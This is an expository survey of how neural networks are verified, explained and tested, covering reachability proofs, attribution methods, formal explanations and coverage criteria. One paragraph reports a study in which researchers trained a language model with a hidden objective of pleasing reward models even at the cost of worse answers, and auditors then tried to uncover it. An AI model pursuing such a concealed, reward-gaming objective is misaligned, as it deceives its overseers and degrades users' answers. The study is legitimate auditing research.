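Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system, which avoids having to define a pedestrian in pixels. Engineers can write "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" as an inequality, without referring to pixels or labels. The verifier then has to reason about the vehicle and its surroundings as well as the network.

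Researchers call this closed-loop verification, because the network's output changes the situation it responds to next. The state x, such as the positions and speeds of two cars, changes according to an equation of motion, ẋ = f(x, u). At fixed intervals the network reads x and sets the control u. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's outputs for them. It then computes a set that contains every state the system could reach before the next reading, and repeats both steps from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

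Errors in the bounds accumulate from step to step. Suppose the motion turns a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier encloses the result in an upright square. Each enclosing square is √2 times as wide as the one before. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed set is 16 times as wide. Interval arithmetic also ignores the dependence between the state x and the control u, just as it does between neurons that share inputs.

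In 2026, a friendly competition on such problems included four tools and 12 benchmarks, with no ranking. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tools limit this growth. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach represent the motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval added to cover the error. CROWN-Reach combines these polynomials with linear bounds on the network, which preserves the link between x and u.

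| System | Controller | Starting states | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Five layers of 20 neurons, acting every 0.1 s | Cars 79 to 100 m apart, each speed known to within 0.2 m/s | A safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead starts to slow down |
| Cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight | Three hidden ReLU layers, acting every second | Four state variables, each within a range 0.1 wide | All four stay between −2 and 2 for 20 s |
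| Simple model of a car | One hidden layer of 500 neurons, acting every 0.2 s | Position within a square 0.05 wide | The car reaches a target region within 10 s |

These properties are close to what an engineer would want to know, but each proof would cover a narrow situation. The cart's starting states fill less than one two-millionth of the region it has to stay in. In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead brakes with one fixed command, and the controller receives exact distances and speeds instead of camera or radar measurements. The proofs also cover limited times, so a proof for five seconds doesn't establish what happens after that. One way to cover longer periods is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that provably keeps falling as the system settles. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team cut the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more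 than half in 2025.

In another benchmark, VerticalCAS, nine small networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. A near mid-air collision is defined as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The environment model assumes that the other aircraft flies level towards the first one and that the pilot accelerates as advised, so a proof would not cover a case where the other aircraft starts to climb.

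The tools may also change the problem they analyse. immrax can currently analyse only controllers that react continuously, so it ignores the intervals between readings. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds could behave differently from the continuous one in the proof. CORA starts by simulating random runs to look for violations. Simulation only approximates continuous motion, so CORA checks any violation it finds by repeating that run with sound bounds.

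### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Seshia and colleagues proposed a similar approach for advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call for a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

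Later that year, Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like such rules. Even if they did, Dickson argued, a prover would need accurate models and data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to obtain for an AI system acting in the real world.

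Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal answers part of this objection. Its guarantee is relative to the world model and can be a limit on the probability of harm, and the model must represent its own uncertainty. Engineers already rely on approximate models with safety margins, so an incomplete model can still support a useful guarantee. This is a good answer for cruise control, where a few equations describe the motion well, but it is much less convincing for an AI system that gives people advice, because the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice and the specification would have to define harm.

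Widening the model does not solve the problem because, as Seshia and colleagues warn, a model that allows too much behaviour produces many spurious errors. If the model lets the car ahead stop instantly, for example, the verifier will find collisions that no controller could avoid. They suggest working out which assumptions are sufficient for the guarantee and having the system monitor them while it runs. A car could check that the vehicle ahead is not braking harder than the proof assumed, but it would still need a safe fallback if the assumption failed. Seshia and colleagues had found such assumptions automatically only in simple cases.

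### Proofs about ordinary code

AI has recently made proofs about conventional software much faster to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), whereas formal verification of this kind has historically required years of expert effort.

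The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into formal properties. For each of 239 entry points, the proof establishes that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, checked them against the properties. If Claude had made an error in a proof, the kernel would have rejected it.

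These proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, a single thread, and a fixed amount of memory. The libraries may still have other bugs, such as returning a wrong answer without crashing.

Google DeepMind followed in November with proofs about the messaging protocol Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. The proven properties include secrecy and authentication, which are much richer than the absence of crashes. The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

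When proofs are this easy to produce, more of the risk lies in the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells verification services, gives an example from a study of AI tools that translate mathematics into formal language. One tool had to translate the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. It silently declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Similarly, if someone mistypes the input limits for a neural network so that no input satisfies them, a sound verifier will correctly report that no counterexample exists.

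The number of inputs was no obstacle to proofs about the libraries, even though the number of possible files under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits and is far larger than the number of images in any perturbation set discussed so far. Ordinary code has a structure that proofs can use. For example, a loop that reads a file may check before each step that its position is still inside the file, and one argument about that check covers every step, however long the file is. The weights of a trained network do not normally provide such a rule, so the proofs about the libraries are not by themselves a reason to expect similar progress on learned systems.

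Ordinary code is also easier to repair than a network. Claude patched the bugs it found in the libraries, but a developer who finds a counterexample in a network usually has no faulty line to correct. Retraining may change the network's behaviour on many other inputs, so earlier proofs no longer apply.

The largest difference is in the property being proved. Claude could probably prove that an image library does not crash, and prove the same property for the software that runs a neural network. The second proof would establish that the software always returns a label, but that label could still be wrong, such as "road" for a pedestrian. If proofs took less work to produce, developers could still use them to close some of the gaps described above, for example by showing that a certificate checker is correct, or that the code on a particular chip computes the network to within a stated rounding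 error.

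## Checking a model through explanations of its outputs

Proving that a network is robust requires a specification, and most tasks involving photographs or text don't have one. But people can often recognise a bad reason for an output. Explanation methods, also known as explainable AI or XAI, try to use this ability by showing which parts of an input, or which features inside the network, an output depended on. A reviewer then judges whether those parts or features are relevant to the task.

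Suppose a network labels a photograph "horse" and the explanation highlights the animal. If the network relied on the animal alone, it should give the same label when the fence, sky or caption changes. Inspecting one photograph would then support a claim about many untested ones. This argument fails if the explanation doesn't match what the network relied on, or if the network relies on something else once the input changes.

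### How attribution methods work

Attribution methods give every input number a score. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how the main methods differ. It computes

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

At the input (0.6, 0.1) both neurons are on, so y = 2x1 = 1.2.

A gradient map shows how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. Here the gradient is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

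Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline b, which stands for the absence of information. For photographs, b is often a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the score of input i as

(xi − bi) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xi dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b). With the baseline (0, 0), both neurons are active along the whole line, so the score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for x1 and 0.1 × 0 = 0 for x2.

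Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a model's output backwards, one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the example, the first neuron's share of the 1.2 output is 0.7, with 0.6 from x1 and 0.1 from x2. The second neuron's share is 0.5, with 0.6 from x1 and −0.1 from x2. The totals are again 1.2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

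SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It moves the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, in every possible order, and averages the change in y that each feature makes. If x1 is moved first, it raises y from 0 to 1.2 and x2 adds nothing. If x2 is moved first, it raises y to 0.1 and x1 adds 1.1. The averages are 1.15 for x1 and 0.05 for x2. In practice, SHAP averages over many baselines from the training data and uses a sample of the possible orders, because there are too many to try them all.

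| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| LRP | 1.2 | 0 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 1.15 | 0.05 |

Raising x2 from 0.1 to 1 turns the second neuron off and increases y from 1.2 to 1.6, even though x2 has a score of 0. A reviewer might wrongly conclude from that score that the output is robust to changes in x2. Changing the baseline can also change a score from 0 to −0.6 for the same network and input.

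### A shortcut in horse photographs

The best-known success of these methods was finding a flaw in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns across an image. The two seemed almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

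The network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag there, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag also helped the classifier on the test, and its score did not reveal the problem.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested.

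Experts can't examine thousands of heatmaps this way, so the team also grouped similar heatmaps automatically. For horses, this produced four groups: two focused on the tag, one on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other riding equipment. The method also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when looking through its heatmaps. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the uniform blue padding the software had added at the edges of the pictures.

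These cases show that explanations can reveal a lack of robustness. It is harder to show that a model is robust from a heatmap that looks right, because that inference assumes the heatmap would have looked wrong if the model relied on a shortcut.

### Maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change substantially. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct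 labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

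With integrated gradients, randomising the top layers was enough to remove any correlation between the old and new scores when the signs of the scores were taken into account. But a person could still make out the bird in the map after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. A reviewer could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

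Whether guided backpropagation passes the test may depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. When a picture contains a single object, an edge detector and a good explanation will highlight much the same pixels, so the original result may have been partly due to the choice of pictures.

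### Shortcuts that the reviewer does not know about

A reviewer who already suspects that a model relies on a copyright tag can look for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case, in which the reviewer doesn't suspect anything. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as having the shortcut if adding this signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

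On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps of the shortcut models scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. The maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a reviewer could wrongly conclude that a normal model relied on the tag. The methods were also poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

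The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
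|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious about the shortcut model, but only the group that had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected it. The concept method measures how much a prediction depends on concepts the user has chosen, so someone must first think to include the shortcut.

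Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps do contain the information, even if people can't see it. For each of three artificial signals, they trained 100 models on simple synthetic images with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained another classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of model had produced it. This classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

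This is good evidence that the problem lies partly in how people read the maps. But the second classifier learned from examples the researchers had labelled, all with the same known signal. Someone auditing a real model for an unknown shortcut would have no such examples.

### Changing the map but not the output

An attacker can also tamper with an explanation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) started with a photograph and a target heatmap taken from a different photograph. They used gradient descent to find a small change to the pixels that made the heatmap match the target while the network's output stayed almost the same. They tried this on 100 images for each of six methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and LRP. The label never changed, and the new heatmaps closely resembled their targets. One manipulated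 photograph produced a heatmap that read "this explanation was manipulated".

The two-neuron network shows why this is possible. At (0.6, 0.59) both neurons are on and the gradient is (2, 0). At (0.6, 0.61) the second neuron is off and the gradient is (1, 1), although y rises only from 1.20 to 1.21. A large network has many boundaries where the gradient jumps like this, so an attacker can move the input across them while keeping the output nearly constant.

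Dombrowski and colleagues reduced the problem by computing the explanation from a version of the network in which a smooth curve replaces each ReLU. This made the explanation maps much harder, though not impossible, to manipulate. But the explanation then describes a slightly different network from the one in use.

### What a score cannot determine

Better-designed scores would not solve every problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for all methods that are both complete and linear, properties that the methods' designers usually present as advantages. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated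 gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose a model f takes one feature, an applicant's income, and outputs the probability of a loan. Income is scaled so that this applicant's value is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires income's attribution score to be f(1) − f(0). In model A, the probability is 0.5 at every income. In model B, it is 0.5 at an income of 0, falls to 0.3 at 0.9, then climbs to 0.5 at 1 and 0.7 at 1.1. Both models give income a score of 0. A small rise in income would help the applicant under model B but make no difference under model A, so nobody can tell from the score whether it would help.

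The theorem extends this to any number of features. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size are. Under these assumptions, any rule that uses the score to decide between two kinds of local behaviour satisfies

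sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where each term is the rule's success rate on the worst model of its kind. Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin also gets a total of 1.

This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might rarely produce the troublesome models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image-based. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether changing it would affect the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images.

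The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people read heatmaps by looking at whole regions. It is still a serious problem for anyone trying to infer robustness to pixel changes from pixel scores.

Another difficulty arises when two features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels often are. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first feature, and another run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model then changes between runs, while one that stays the same is wrong about at least one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions.

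A more reliable approach is to change the feature and observe the model's output, which is a form of testing and doesn't require an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of a model are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, whether it is sensitive to a 5% change in any of 10 features. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

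### Why the approach favours simple inputs

A bank's loan model might use a few named fields. If an explanation gives the postcode a high score, a reviewer knows what that field means and can judge whether it should matter. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so with an image model the reviewer has to recognise a shape in the highlighted region. This worked for the copyright tag, which was compact, visible and always in a similar place. It would work less well for a blurred background, a slight colour cast or a texture spread across the whole picture.

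Even a readable heatmap explains the model's output for only one input. A car camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 images an hour, so a reviewer who studies 100 heatmaps has covered about three seconds of driving. Grouping similar heatmaps helps, but a rare failure may not form a group.

For many systems, scores for each part of the input do not clearly explain the output. A driving system may combine camera images, radar returns and hundreds of thousands of laser measurements, and a score for one laser measurement means little to a person. In a long text, the meaning may depend on how a clause on page 2 interacts with an exception on page 40, and separate scores for the words do not show that interaction.

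Explanations can also take too long to compute. *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, by Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), describes a learned controller for mobile phone networks that reads transmission rates, packet counts and buffer sizes for every user and adjusts the network every 250 milliseconds. SHAP, by contrast, can take hours to explain a model's overall behaviour. They also warn that explanations alone do not guarantee that a network meets its targets for delay or reliability.

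### Explanations that come with a proof

A formal explanation avoids the problem of unreliable scores by using a verifier. It is a set of features whose values, if held fixed, guarantee that no allowed change to the other features can alter the label. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls such a set minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee.

In the two-neuron network, let both inputs range from −1 to 1 and start again from (0.6, 0.1). If x1 stays at 0.6, y is at least 1.2 whatever the value of x2, so x1 alone explains why y is above 1. It does not explain why y is below 1.5, because x2 = 1 gives y = 1.6. Fixing only x2 isn't enough either, so explaining why y is below 1.5 requires both inputs. This formal explanation correctly shows that x2 can matter, which a score of 0 does not.

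The standard way to find a minimal set is to go through the features one at a time. The verifier lets the next feature vary, together with all those already freed. If it proves that the label can't change, the feature stays free. If it finds a counterexample, the feature becomes part of the explanation. Each step needs one verifier call, which can take exponential time in the worst case. An image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 calls, which take about 13 hours at a minute per call. An image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 calls, which take about 35 days at the same rate.

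Real verifiers also run out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives the example of a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. The verifier frees six of them, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on features 7 and 9. The usual method puts all three remaining features in the explanation, although the two on which the verifier timed out may be irrelevant. On a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, the same method produced an explanation that covered much of a handwritten digit and was of little use to a reader.

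They solve this by reporting the undecided features separately and letting them vary in later steps. For the digit, the features with a genuine counterexample formed a small group of pixels that pointed to a recognisable change in the digit's shape. Reporting the two groups separately is more informative, but it also shows how many features the verifier could not decide.

Another way to save time is to free many pixels at once. Two pixels that are harmless separately may change the label together, so *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to add up the worst-case effects of all the pixels in a group. For example, if the correct label leads by at least 1 and each of 90 pixels can reduce the lead by at most 0.01, the verifier can free all 90 in one step. The method produced explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs, which exact methods could not handle.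 Because the bounds are loose, these explanations may include pixels that the network does not need.

A formal explanation is evidence only of local robustness, around one photograph and with the pixels in the explanation held fixed. Those pixels may also be scattered across the image in a pattern that means nothing to a person.

### Features inside large language models

For language models, researchers have increasingly looked for explanations inside the network instead of scoring words. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large collection. People, or another model, then label each feature by examining the texts that activate it. A feature might correspond to a city, a type of programming error or flattery. This makes explanations easier to read, because a reviewer can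 consider a named concept instead of thousands of scores.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Their autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity they studied, so some of the model's behaviour may depend on the variation they did not capture.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues measured what such tools can contribute to an audit. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned reward models tend to rate highly, even when this made its answers worse. Reward models are the programs that grade answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and probing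 conversations. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

This is better than the heatmap studies did on unknown shortcuts, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. The researchers had also planted the objective, and the teams knew they were looking for something. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether it has no hidden shortcut or the search missed one.

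## Software testing techniques applied to learned models

Changing a feature and observing the output, instead of relying on an explanation, is a form of software testing. Software engineers have long experience of choosing test cases, judging results and measuring how thorough their tests are, but researchers have had to adapt many of these techniques for learned models.

### Accuracy on held-out data

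In the standard machine-learning test, developers set aside some of their labelled examples, train the network on the rest, and count how many of the held-out examples it gets right. A network that has only memorised its training data will do badly. Ashmore and colleagues explain that if the error is too high, developers go back to collecting data or training the network.

Suppose a network labels 97% of 10,000 held-out images correctly. If these images are a random sample of what the network will meet in use, its accuracy in use is within about 0.3 percentage points of 97%, with 95% confidence. This is a strong result, but it depends on the images being such a sample. Suppose 20 of the images show fog and the network gets all 20 wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the developers may never notice them. In a town where half the images show fog, the same network would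 be right less than half the time.

Held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so they share its flaws. This is why the problem with the copyright tags in the horse photographs did not show up in the test scores. Developers can add test images chosen for a purpose, such as extra pictures of fog, but then the overall score no longer estimates accuracy in use. It makes more sense to report a separate score for each group.

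### Deciding whether an output is right

Testing a network on new inputs requires a way to decide whether each output is right, which software testers call a test oracle. For a program that sorts numbers, the oracle can be a few lines of code that check the order. For a network that recognises pedestrians, the obvious oracle is a person who looks at every picture, but this is too slow and expensive for millions of tests. Testers call the lack of a practical oracle the oracle problem.

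*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a common substitute for knowing the right label of every changed image. It starts from images with known labels, and a changed image passes if the network gives it the same label as a known image within a chosen distance. This again tests local robustness, so it has the same weakness. A small distance in pixels does not guarantee that the right label stays the same.

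Another substitute is to compare several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an input, at least one is wrong. The tool described in *DeepXplore* (2017) searches for such disagreements. This method misses errors that all the networks make, and such shared errors are likely if the networks learned from data with the same gaps.

Metamorphic testing compares two outputs of the same network. The tester picks a change to the input and states how it should affect the output. Suppose a network receives a picture from a car's camera and outputs a steering angle of 3 degrees to the left. Adding light fog to the picture should hardly change the angle. If the network then outputs 12 degrees to the right, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, and the tester has found an error without knowing the correct angle.

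DeepTest, a 2018 tool for testing driving networks, applied this idea with changes such as shifting and rotating the picture. DeepRoad used an image generator to add rain or snow. Both can turn one unlabelled picture into many tests.

A metamorphic test checks whether a network's outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct, so a network that always steers straight ahead passes the fog test on every picture. The relation being tested may also be wrong. For example, mirroring a picture may not simply turn 3 degrees left into 3 degrees right, because the mirrored picture also puts the car on the wrong side of the road. Changing a picture can also destroy the information the network needs. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that many pictures generated by DeepXplore and DeepTest were completely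 white but kept their original labels. No driver could choose a steering angle from a white picture, so a "failure" on one doesn't show a fault in the network.

### Counting active neurons

Testers also need to know how thorough their tests are. The share of code that the tests have run is no help, because almost any image runs all the code of a neural network. DeepXplore therefore introduced neuron coverage, which counts neurons instead of lines of code:

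neuron coverage = (neurons whose value exceeds a threshold t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, is based on the idea that each neuron detects some feature, so a neuron that never becomes active represents untested behaviour. The standard set of 10,000 test images activated 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits.

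The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows the weakness of this measure. The input (1, 0) switches both neurons on, so a single test gives 100% coverage. Suppose the network is meant to output 2x1 whenever x1 is at least zero. It correctly outputs 2 at (1, 0), but at (0, 1) it outputs 1 instead of 0. A tester who stopped at full coverage would miss this error.

Harel-Canada and colleagues give a similar example from driving. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture containing both gives full coverage, even if the tester never tries an empty road or a stop sign with no vehicle. Neuron coverage can therefore reach 100% with only one of the many possible combinations of active and inactive neurons tested.

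Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Using the same images, Harel-Canada and colleagues measured two equally valid coverage figures for one 56-layer image network, 95% with a threshold of 0 and 1.3% with a threshold of 0.75.

Researchers have proposed finer criteria that are harder to satisfy:

| Criterion | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k equal parts of the range of values that a neuron had on the training data |
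| Boundary coverage | Push a neuron's value outside that range |
| Top-k coverage | Make a neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | Show that switching one neuron can switch a neuron in the next layer |

### From aviation software to pairs of neurons

Sign-sign coverage comes from MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), which DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues use this decision as an example:

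(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4.

There are eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | True | False | False |
| 2 | True | False | True | True |
| 3 | False | False | True | False |
| 4 | False | True | True | True |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a is above 3, and the decision changes. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for b, and tests 1 and 4 for c.

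Sun and colleagues treat each neuron in a network as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if both neurons change between on and off from one input to the other, while the rest of the earlier layer stays in the same state. Suppose the two-neuron network feeds a third neuron, ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). At (0.5, 0.8), h1 and the third neuron are on and h2 is off. At (−0.5, 0), all three are off, so these two inputs cover the pair of h1 and the third neuron. Three further criteria replace one or both of the on/off changes with a large change in value.

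Their tool finds such inputs by starting from a known image and fixing which neurons are on, which makes the network linear. A linear-programming solver then finds the closest image that produces the required switch. This works on small networks, but for large ones they use a gradient search that may miss suitable inputs. The number of neuron pairs also grows quickly (two layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000), so on the large image classifier VGG-16 they tested a random sample of 2,000 pairs of neuron groups.

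### Whether coverage tracks faults

Sun and colleagues reached sign-sign coverage of 87–100% on ten small digit-recognition networks, and 6–19% of the generated test pairs were adversarial examples. The procedure therefore finds errors, but these results do not show that it finds them because of coverage.

Li and colleagues (2019) offered another explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it. A tool that searches near a known image for unusual neuron behaviour is therefore likely to find adversarial examples whichever neurons it targets. They concluded that earlier work had probably found faults because of this search rather than because of high coverage.

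Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between coverage and faults on a larger scale. They took two standard attacks and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across a layer, which raises neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using eight networks for digits, small photographs and driving. They then correlated coverage with the attack's success rate, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the possible labels. Each row of the table covers 64 correlations, and "strong" means at least 0.7.

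| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause an error | 2 | 33 |
| Natural appearance | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of predicted labels | 3 | 21 |

One experiment started with 30 images of each digit and altered them to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images "8", because images of an 8 tend to activate more of its neurons. A testing tool can therefore maximise coverage by making images look like an 8.

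The negative correlations with errors are weaker evidence than they look, because the added term competes with the attack. Giving the term more weight will tend to raise coverage and make the attack less successful, even if coverage itself does no harm. The attack's average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. Still, if high coverage reliably indicated a good test suite, more than two of the correlations should have been strongly positive.

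Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided test generation with gradient-based attacks. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended this work and confirmed that the gradient-based attacks found more failures. However, retraining a network on the inputs generated by the attacks did not repair the failures that the coverage-guided methods found. The two approaches seem to find partly different faults, which is a reason to keep some coverage-guided tests even if they find fewer.

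### What coverage may be good for

Supporters of coverage can reply that adversarial examples are the wrong way to judge it. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 version of their work, Sun, Huang and colleagues accept that test suites focused on adversarial examples are poor at checking whether a network does its ordinary job. They propose that coverage should measure variety instead. To test this, they measured coverage on images of the digit 0, then added the other digits one at a time. Neuron coverage was above 90% with only zeros, so it could rise little as they added the other nine digits. Sign-sign coverage started low and rose steadily with each addition.

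This is a good argument for sign-sign coverage over neuron coverage, but a tester who has labelled images can count the images of each digit directly. Coverage would be more useful if it revealed kinds of variety that nobody had labelled, and the digit experiment does not test that. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which Sun co-wrote, however, reports that many existing criteria are not sensitive to the variety of functions a test suite exercises or to its ability to find defects.

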